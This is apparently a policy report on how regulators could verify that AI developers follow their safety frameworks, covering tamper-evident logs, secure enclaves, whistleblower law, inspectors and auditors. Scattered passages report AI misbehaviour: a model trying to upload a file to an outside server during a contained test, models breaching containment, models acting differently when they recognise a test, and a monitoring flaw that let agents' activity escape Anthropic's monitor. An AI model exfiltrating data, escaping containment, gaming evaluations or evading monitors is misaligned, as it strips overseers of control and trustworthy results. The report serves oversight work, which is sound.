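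AISI does not claim its tests can determine whether companies follow their frameworks. Inc. Russia reports that the institute's leaders, in a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November, noted that developers set their own limits on acceptable risk and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to them. The institute plans to publish draft standards on monitoring, transparency and risk management, but these will be voluntary. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants independent experts to be able to check developers and has offered them AISI's help.

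### Logs that reveal changes

Officials who rely on a company's records need to know that nobody has rewritten them. A tamper-evident log lets them check this using hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Each new entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing any earlier entry would change the latest hash.

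Suppose the company in the earlier example records on 1 March that its threshold is 20 solved tasks, and sends the latest hash to the regulator that evening. The regulator learns nothing about the log's contents. On 5 March, a manager sees a score of 33 and wants to raise the threshold to 35. If the manager adds an entry, officials who later read the log will see both numbers and their order. If the manager rewrites the old entry, the log will no longer match the hash the regulator received on 1 March.

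The log proves that an entry existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but not that the entry was true or that every test was recorded. A company could also keep two logs, one with a threshold of 20 and one with 35, and later produce whichever suited it. A regulator can prevent this by registering a single log for each model and accepting no other. The regulator also has to receive the hashes as the company makes them, because otherwise the company could alter an entry and recalculate the whole chain.

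This technology is mature enough that web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to help expose fraudulent website certificates. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to keep their evaluation records this way.

### Signed records of a test

A digital signature connects a record to whoever made it. The signer uses a secret key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An AI company's testing software could sign a record of every run, including the hash of the model's weights, the version of the test, the number of attempts and the score. If the hash differs from the released model's, officials know that the company tested another version. They can't tell from the hash whether the difference matters, because even a trivial change to the weights produces a new hash.

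The signature is only as trustworthy as the person or machine that holds the key. If the company controls the key, it can sign an invented score. The signed record is still useful because the company cannot deny making the claim, but it does not prove that the test took place.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which the key stays inside secure hardware and signs only what a particular model produces with particular settings. An auditor could then confirm which model gave an answer without seeing its weights. According to the paper, this offers no protection if the company controls the whole system used to certify the hardware. The identifiers that companies already attach to answers, called "system fingerprints", are less reliable, and the paper reports that some appeared under more than one model name.

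### Tests in secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. It could let an official test a model without obtaining the weights, and without showing the company the questions. Trask and colleagues explain how this works:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
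2. When the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of its software and signs the results. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The company and the tester each compare the attestation with the software they agreed to use. If it doesn't match, they send nothing.
4. The company sends the model and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted. Each side has approved the code that will run.
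5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the keys to everything else.

The tester can then be confident that this software ran these questions on the model the company supplied, as long as the chip's secrets have not leaked, the software has no serious flaws, and the chip maker and cloud provider are not conspiring against the tester. The enclave does not prove that the company gave its customers the same model. To check that, officials would need to compare the hash of the tested weights with one from the system that serves the public. The enclave also cannot prevent a misleading result if the model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it.

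As of 2026, the method had been used only in pilots. Trask and colleagues used it to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. They describe this as the first use of the technology to protect both a company's advanced model and another organisation's secret test. A 2024 pilot with AISI and Anthropic used GPT-2, a very old model, and five sample questions.

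The Gemini pilot also had gaps that would matter in an enforcement case. Google supplied the model and the cloud service, and its services also signed and verified the attestation, so the tester still had to trust Google. The tester also agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of Google's code, some of which was proprietary. The pilot needed less than 5% extra computing. Legal agreements and code review took more effort, but a regulator could reduce both by approving a standard setup once and using it for every company. The pilot did not try running a model across many connected machines, which the largest models will need.

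*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes running tests in secure hardware and publishing the signed results in a public register. If each entry were dated, an official could see from the register that a company had tested a certain model before releasing it, but not whether managers had considered the score.

### Accounting for computing power

Signed test records and logs will not cover a model that a company conceals. Checks on computing use might reveal such a model, because training it uses thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check what those chips are doing. Security features in the chips can record traces of their activity. Devices on the cables between chips can copy the data passing through them and compare it with the work the company declared. Power meters and other sensors can estimate total computing, while separate trusted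 machines rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The company declares 5 million for training, 1.5 million for serving customers and 0.2 million for tests and experiments, or 6.7 million in all. Power readings suggest that the chips ran for 7.1 million. The difference of 0.4 million chip-hours is equivalent to about 560 chips running all month. The company would need to explain that gap if the estimate is accurate to within 2%, but an error of 10% could account for all of it.

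These totals would not reveal a skipped test, because a test that takes 300 chip-hours uses about 0.004% of the data centre's capacity, far less than any power meter could detect. To find a skipped test, officials would need the records of individual computing jobs, which show what ran, on which chips and when. The method also assumes that officials know about every data centre the company uses, including rented ones.

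Baker and colleagues were considering international agreements, under which a government might go to great lengths to hide a violation. Some of the chip features they describe are already common, but engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested much of the rest. Until they make substantial progress, a determined state could probably evade all three technical checks. A domestic regulator, however, can start with the developer's bills for cloud computing and electricity.

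## Employees, victims, rivals and watchdog groups as sources

Computing bills and test logs are most useful to an official who already suspects a lapse. An engineer whose manager told her to skip a test can give the official a reason to suspect one, along with the model's name and the date. An auditor would search for lapses systematically, but a regulator without auditors depends more on people who come across them while doing something else, such as the trading-company employee who reported Toshiba Machine's sales or the researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars.

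### Who exposed large corporate frauds

The best evidence on such people comes from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They drew the cases from investor lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, leaving out those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

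In 64 cases the company exposed the fraud itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, while journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each. External auditors exposed 10.5% and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%.

Dyck and colleagues explain this pattern partly by how hard it is for each group to get information. Employees learn about a fraud by doing their jobs, whereas a short seller has to dig through accounts. Groups with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud than groups without it, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the biggest cases.

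The study can't cover frauds that nobody caught or that a company stopped before the public heard of them. It may also understate the role of employees, because a fraud that an employee secretly revealed to a journalist would be counted as the journalist's discovery. Employees could well account for a larger share of discoveries at AI developers. Investors may lose nothing when a company skips a safety test, so short sellers have little reason to look for skipped tests.

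### Protection and payment

Employees who speak up often say their company retaliated. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. In 45% of cases, the employee did not come forward by name.

Congress gave corporate whistleblowers legal protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this had any effect, though their data end only two years later. They did find that financial rewards had an effect. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards matter most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries, and those who won such cases collected $46.7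 million on average. An earlier version of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), found that the rewards had not led to more frivolous suits.

Congress extended the idea to securities law in 2010. The SEC now pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in a case, if these exceed $1 million and the information was original. An informant can stay anonymous by working through a lawyer. The largest known award, made in 2023, was almost $279 million. Offering rewards can also create a lot of sorting work. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received more than 24,000 whistleblower tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. The number of awards doesn't show how many violations would have stayed hidden without the programme.

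SB 53 offers informants no reward, and paying them 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, as the SEC does, would not help much. Even the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would bring an informant only $100,000 to $300,000, less than many senior AI researchers earn in a year. A larger, fixed reward that is not tied to the penalty would be a stronger incentive.

### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw) for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can go to the Attorney General, who runs a hotline, to a federal authority,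 or to someone inside the company with authority over them or power to investigate.

It is unclear exactly which whistleblowers SB 53 protects. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, says the law's definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risk.

This uncertainty matters less for checking whether a developer follows its framework, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 leaves that protection intact. Failing to follow the framework violates SB 53, so even an accountant who learns that the company skipped a promised test can report it with protection. Only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, such as one created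 by a threshold so high that a dangerous model passes, but those reports concern whether the framework is adequate rather than whether the company follows it.

California's SB 53 does not require harm to occur before it protects people who speak up, although San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* suggests that it does. The article's criticism that the law leaves out contractors is stronger. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and company officers, but legislators removed them in September 2025. LawAI points out that companies often use contractors to attack their models in tests and to evaluate safety. A contractor who ran a promised test, or who knows that nobody ran it, may therefore have no protection. The same is true of outside evaluation firms.

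A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must update the person who made a report every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Directors who have seen a report will find it hard to claim later that they believed a false public statement in good faith.

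An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but must have reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry could lose both their anonymity and their legal claim. LawAI also notes that the law does not forbid a company from trying to identify the informant.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues and can make the company pay her lawyers. The judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the lawsuit is a bigger threat to a large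 developer.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Governor and Legislature a yearly report on what covered employees have disclosed. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) describes the report as anonymised and aggregated. The report may undercount tips that developers broke their frameworks, since employees outside the covered group can report those under the general law.

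### New York, the EU and Congress

The table compares the main rules by asking whether an insider could use them to report that a company had skipped a promised test.

| Rule | Who can use it | What they can report | Would a skipped test count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| California's general law | Any employee | A violation of any law | Yes |
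| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Yes, once the RAISE Act applies in 2027 |
| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | A violation of the AI Act | Probably, if the provider needed the test to meet its duty to assess systemic risks |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal AI law, or failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Only if it amounted to such a failure |

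New York relies on its existing whistleblower law instead of adding whistleblower rules to the RAISE Act. The existing law is broader than California's, but it probably does not protect staff at a developer's San Francisco offices.

The EU's tool makes it easier for the regulator to ask informants follow-up questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, informants can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer the AI Office's questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The office aims to report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim, a European law journal. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting violations of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and, unlike SB 53, relatives of the informant. An engineer in California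 could report to the AI Office, but if she were fired for it, she would have difficulty using European law to get her job back.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has support from both parties in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January. Because no federal law requires developers to follow a safety framework, the bill would protect contractors better when they report a dangerous lapse than when they report only that a developer broke its framework.

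### Confidentiality agreements and small teams

Companies worry that whistleblowers will give away trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that this was one reason for narrowing the protections. The concern is reasonable when an employee talks to a journalist or a competitor, but SB 53 does not expressly protect disclosures to the public. The concern is much weaker when an employee reports to the Attorney General, whose staff already handle confidential records.

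SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent a protected report. Financial pressure can be less obvious than a contractual ban. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told senators in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company. OpenAI said that year that it would not enforce such terms. SB 53 has no provision on companies taking back equity, so an employee who lost shares after making a report would have to persuade a court that the loss was retaliation.

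OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 shows a limit of SB 53's protection for employees. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company suspected them of passing details of model designs to an outside researcher, and that its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. The three deny breaking any rules. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whichever account is right, SB 53 does not list outside researchers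 or evaluators as recipients, so an employee who confides in one cannot count on the law's protection.

Informants are also easy to identify in a small team. Suppose only six people know that the company skipped a cyber test on one model. If the Attorney General demands the records of that test a week after receiving a tip, the company can guess that one of the six talked, and its access logs may show who opened the file. Officials could instead demand the records of every test on the last four models, which would give them more to read but make the request look routine. They should also avoid quoting a leaked document, because a company can give each recipient a slightly different copy and use the quote to identify who leaked it.

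Some tips will be wrong. For example, an engineer may report a missing test that another team ran. Others will be self-serving, such as a report from an employee who expects to lose his job and hopes that reporting will protect him. SB 53 gives him limited protection, since the company can still dismiss him for unrelated conduct. In both cases, officials can use the tip to choose which log to request and rely on the log as evidence. Checking the engineer's mistaken report would then take a few files from the company and a few hours of officials' time.

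Tips are useful only if officials can recognise the serious ones. California's Attorney General had announced plans to hire an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, but one person could not assess many technical reports at once.

### Victims, customers and rivals

Outsiders can notice what a model does without knowing what its developer promised. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before it knew OpenAI was responsible (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A victim's logs can establish when an attack began and what the intruder did, and the company under suspicion cannot edit them. But the logs don't show whether the developer had switched on the monitoring its framework described.

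California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The state defines those incidents narrowly, which limits this channel too, though a victim can always write to the Attorney General.

In the EU, any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but not for complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, which include assessing systemic risks. Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They must identify themselves, give reasons and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged violation.

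Such a customer may notice that a model's behaviour changed overnight even though the provider announced no new version. That would be useful evidence in a dispute over which model users had been getting, like the one about Google's Deep Think. But a customer rarely sees the provider's internal tests, and a small company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

Rivals have the skill to test a model properly and a commercial reason to publicise a bad result. In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere said that a model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a contained test, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A regulator could ask for Cohere's logs and have someone else repeat the test, and Cohere's motive would not matter if the result was the same.

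### What watchdog groups can find

Watchdog groups such as the Midas Project list the commitments in a company's safety framework, record each model release, and look in the system card for evidence that the company met each commitment. They also save old versions of frameworks to spot changes.

If a company commits in its framework to publishing certain test results for every release, a watchdog group can check whether any are missing. When one is missing, the company may have skipped the test, forgotten to publish the result or redacted it. The group can ask about it, and if the question is specific, the company may give an answer that officials can later hold it to. But this check won't detect a result the company invented.

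The method works best for finding missing documents and contradictions. Gallagher notes that xAI published its full framework six months after its own deadline, which anyone could confirm from the dates. The company also released a model that scored far above its 50% limit for lying, then another, Grok 4.1 Thinking, that scored 49%. Outsiders can see that the second score complies, but not how many versions the company tested or whether it had trained the model on similar questions.

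Comparison also depends on how much a company discloses. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex partly on a note in OpenAI's system card. A company that left out such a note would be harder to criticise, so public scrutiny can give companies a reason to disclose less. SB 53's ban on misleading statements counters this incentive only if someone inside the company, or an official with a subpoena, discovers the omission. For models that only staff use, there may be no public report to compare.

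### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

In June 2026 the European Commission gave outsiders a formal role by appointing 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) describes the panel's powers. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the most strictly regulated group. The Commission can then use its formal powers over the provider. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse to do so.

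The Commission can already request information without an alert from the scientific panel, so the panel's main contribution may be expertise and public pressure. Alerts also concern risk, so they may not cover a company that breaks a promise about a low-risk model. But the panel can help officials ask better questions. After a special meeting on 9 October, it contributed to information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A company that leaves an incident out of its answer risks a fine, and an employee, victim or rival who knows about the incident can expose the omission.

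## The regulator's own inspectors, and what an auditor would add

Employees, victims and rivals can report only what they happen to notice. A regulator with its own staff inside a company can look for lapses without waiting for a tip. American regulators have done this for decades at nuclear plants, banks and drug factories.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Each plant has at least two, and the NRC put the total at about 150 in a 2022 background paper, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. On an ordinary day, a resident inspector visits the control room, reads the operators' logbook, watches a test or repair of an important system, and asks staff whether they have safety concerns.

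The inspector also checks whether managers have fixed the problems on the plant's own list. Inspections of how plants find and correct their own problems have produced more findings than any other kind, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). An official inspecting an AI developer could likewise start with the company's list of overdue tests and unresolved monitoring failures.

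Under a federal rule reproduced by FindLaw, a plant must open its records, premises and activities to inspectors. It must also give them a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them, and "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to a regular employee's. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

When the programme was new, Congress worried that one inspector could not know every technical field and might grow too friendly with plant staff, according to an early NRC report. The agency therefore also sends specialist teams from its regional offices. Resident inspectors must disclose existing relationships with plant staff and leave the plant after seven years at most.

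In March 2026 the NRC voted to cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, while keeping two resident inspectors at each plant. Under the staff's proposal, hours at a typical reactor would fall from 2,018 a year to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). After the current three-year cycle, the agency will also stop staging mock attacks on plants and will instead watch one that the plant runs. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cuts with 25 years of data showing better performance and few findings in several areas. AI regulators have no such record, so the NRC's decision is a poor argument for inspecting AI developers lightly from the start.

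### Examiners in banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, keeps examiners permanently inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Examiners read loan files, board minutes and risk reports, test whether internal controls work, and tell managers what to fix. By law they may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

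Bank examination takes far more people than nuclear inspection. OCC (2026) reports 3,138 employees, 66% of them examiners, and a budget of $1.387 billion. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, says the largest each have hundreds of examiners from several agencies, though it calls its evidence anecdotal.

Even so, examiners can find a problem and fail to get it fixed. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had identified numerous concerns as early as 2018 but did not follow up with early enforcement action, according to Reg Report (2024). Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded in *Bank Supervision* (2024) that the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had weak procedures for escalating such concerns. An AI regulator would likewise need a rule for when an inspector's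 note becomes a formal case.

Examiners who spend years inside one bank may also come to adopt the bank's point of view. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the OCC could do more to prevent this "regulatory capture". The OCC and the Federal Reserve rotate the supervisors of large banks every five years, but in 2024 the FDIC had no such rule for its case managers, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. Some senior examiners must also wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Thomas Curry, who led the OCC under President Obama, wanted to move most embedded examiners out of the banks, but Financial Advisor reports that the plan was dropped under President Trump.

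### Visits to drug factories

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visits drug factories instead of stationing staff there. Often one or two investigators spend about a week on site. They may enter at any reasonable time after showing their credentials and giving written notice. At a prescription drug factory they can read production records and test results, but the law excludes most financial and pricing data. At the end they give managers a written list of problems. If a factory refuses or delays an inspection, the law treats its drugs as adulterated, so the company cannot legally sell them in the United States.

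Many of these visits are unannounced, which makes it harder to alter records beforehand. In January 2014 the FDA barred the drug company Ranbaxy's factory in Toansa, India, from supplying the American market. Inspectors had found that staff retested failed materials until they passed and did not report the failures.

An AI developer could repeat a hacking test until the score fell below the threshold, then report only the last run. The company's summary would show one good result, but an inspector with access to the testing system's log would see every run, unless staff had deleted some.

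### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

Inspectors are expensive, so some regulators let a company's own employees do part of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises Boeing employees to approve much of the company's design work on the agency's behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in this approval programme, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

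The aircraft had new software that could push the nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor's reading. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found that four of the employees acting for the FAA knew of this test, but found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

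Schwab argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that commercial pressure to avoid new pilot training weakened the scrutiny of this software. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the company's delegates said they had experienced undue pressure. Apart from the failure of delegation, two Boeing pilots deceived the FAA staff who set training requirements, as the company admitted in 2021. That deception would have been a problem under any system that relied on the company's statements.

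The FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could. Delegation became dangerous because the delegates depended on Boeing for their pay and careers, and the FAA had too few people to check them. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each new delegate and banned companies from interfering with the delegates' work.

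SB 53 relies on company staff even more heavily. The developer's employees run the tests and judge the results, and they have no duty to the state like the one a Boeing delegate has to the FAA. A regulator could ask each developer to name an employee who must report lapses directly to the regulator, but it would still need its own staff to check that employee's work.

### How many people AI regulators have

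The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handle research, innovation policy and other parts of the AI Act. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small. He cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office's newer duties towards some AI systems will draw on the same staff.

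New York's Department of Financial Services lacks the expertise that its new oversight office will need, according to Schwab. But the state can charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme. California's Attorney General has many lawyers and investigators but had announced plans for only one AI expert.

These regulators have far fewer companies to watch than the OCC, which supervises about 1,000 banks. Twelve companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). That is only a rough estimate of how many companies the regulators watch, because some of the twelve probably earn too little to count as large frontier developers, and some big companies without a framework may count.

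Placing two resident inspectors at each of 12 developers would require 24 people. The OCC's budget works out at about $442,000 per employee, including offices and support. At that rate, 24 inspectors would cost $10.6 million a year, and adding the same number of specialists would bring the total to about $21 million. If the developers split that equally, each would pay about $1.8 million, or less than 0.4% of the $500 million in revenue at which the framework duty begins.

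So a modest inspectorate would be affordable. Recruiting people who understand these systems would be harder, since AI companies can pay them much more. Outside auditors face the same shortage. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, acknowledges that few organisations can assess advanced models.

### What changed when Gujarat's auditors stopped working for their clients

The best evidence on whether outside auditors tell regulators the truth comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the most polluting plants to commission yearly environmental audits, because the regulator's own inspections seemed to have failed. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and sent the regulator a report.

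As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when an honest one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system. Of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 got the new system and 240 kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid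 more to auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'.

| Outcome | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random assignment, central pay and re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Pollution six months after the last audits | Baseline for comparison | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Under the old system, many false readings were just below the legal limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants they had not chosen, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Pollution fell most at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned how much they polluted.

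The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they could not separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of higher pay and re-checks. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Smoke and waste water are easier to check a second time than a decision to release a model. But the experiment is strong evidence that licences and limits on repeat business may not keep auditors honest if the company still chooses and pays them.

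### Illinois's audits and two voluntary proposals

Illinois will rely on auditors whom developers choose. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, examine its internal controls and identify material deviations. According to Cooley, within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

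The state will therefore learn what the auditor found, and will get a yearly check of matters that no employee or victim has complained about. Cooley warns clients that an audit report could show regulators what to investigate. California officials might use the report too, since a company may well write one framework for both states.

Even with the act's limits on fees, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The state could do as Gujarat did, assigning auditors itself and repeating some of their checks. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, developers would pay into a common fund that pays for assessments, so no assessor would be paid directly by the developer it assesses, but someone independent would still have to choose the assessor.

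Before any state required audits, Homewood and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily commission compliance reviews. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to them. A reviewer would split the framework into separate controls, similar to the seven claims about the invented model earlier, and check each one using documents, technical systems and staff interviews. The proposal cites research suggesting that employees perform better when they expect an audit and sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from their managers.

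The weakest version of an outside review would reveal little. An accounting firm would read public documents and organisation charts, and the company would announce that a review had taken place but would not have to change anything. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts would review the company every 12 months, and the company would delay some releases until it complied in key areas. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and might leak secrets. They cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

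The 2026 proposal by Charnock and colleagues goes further by having outside evaluators work inside the developer continuously, with access like that of its own risk staff. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive details but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the board and, as the arrangement matured, to a government body.

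METR tried a small version of this at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring AI agents, and found that changing a single setting made some agents' activity look as if it came from elsewhere, so the monitor ignored it. METR said that an outsider without knowledge of the company's systems would have been very unlikely to find this flaw. An official who asked only for proof that monitoring was switched on could also have missed it.

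The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, but each company can still decide whom to admit and what to show them. Charnock and colleagues focus mainly on whether safeguards work. To check that a company follows its framework, evaluators would need to compare what they see with each promise in it. The paper treats this as a possible extension.

### Referees, licences and insurance

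In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Weil (2026) objects to letting companies choose their evaluators at all. Weil compares such evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that competed for banks' business before the 2008 financial crisis, when an agency that graded strictly could lose customers to a more lenient one.

Supporters of private evaluators want the government to license them and withdraw the licence from any that are too lenient. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House, would require the largest developers to retain such licensed verifiers. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that this would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers to it. Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, criticises OpenAI's rival proposal in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* because developers would retain their own auditor without those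 protections. Weil replies that a government able to spot a lenient verifier would need much of the expertise it was trying to buy in. That is a serious difficulty, but Gujarat's re-checks were a partial solution because officials only had to check whether a second team got the same readings, without judging whether the auditor's methods were good.

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay for the harm, so it has a financial reason to inspect the developer carefully, raise the premium for opaque systems, and insist on better safeguards. It could hire the same specialists an auditor would. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers could pay.

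Weil acknowledges that the incentive is weak for the disasters that safety frameworks mostly address. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year. An insurer with $10 billion in capital cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it has little reason to charge for the rest. Weil therefore wants public oversight of the largest risks, and wants insurers to be required to disclose their assessments and held accountable for false ones.

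Insurers may not want the job either. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to explore excluding AI liabilities from their policies, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see whether clients have the controls they describe, and that cyber insurance matured over about 20 years without solving this problem. In 2022, for example, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the client had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication. Travelers discovered this only after an attack.

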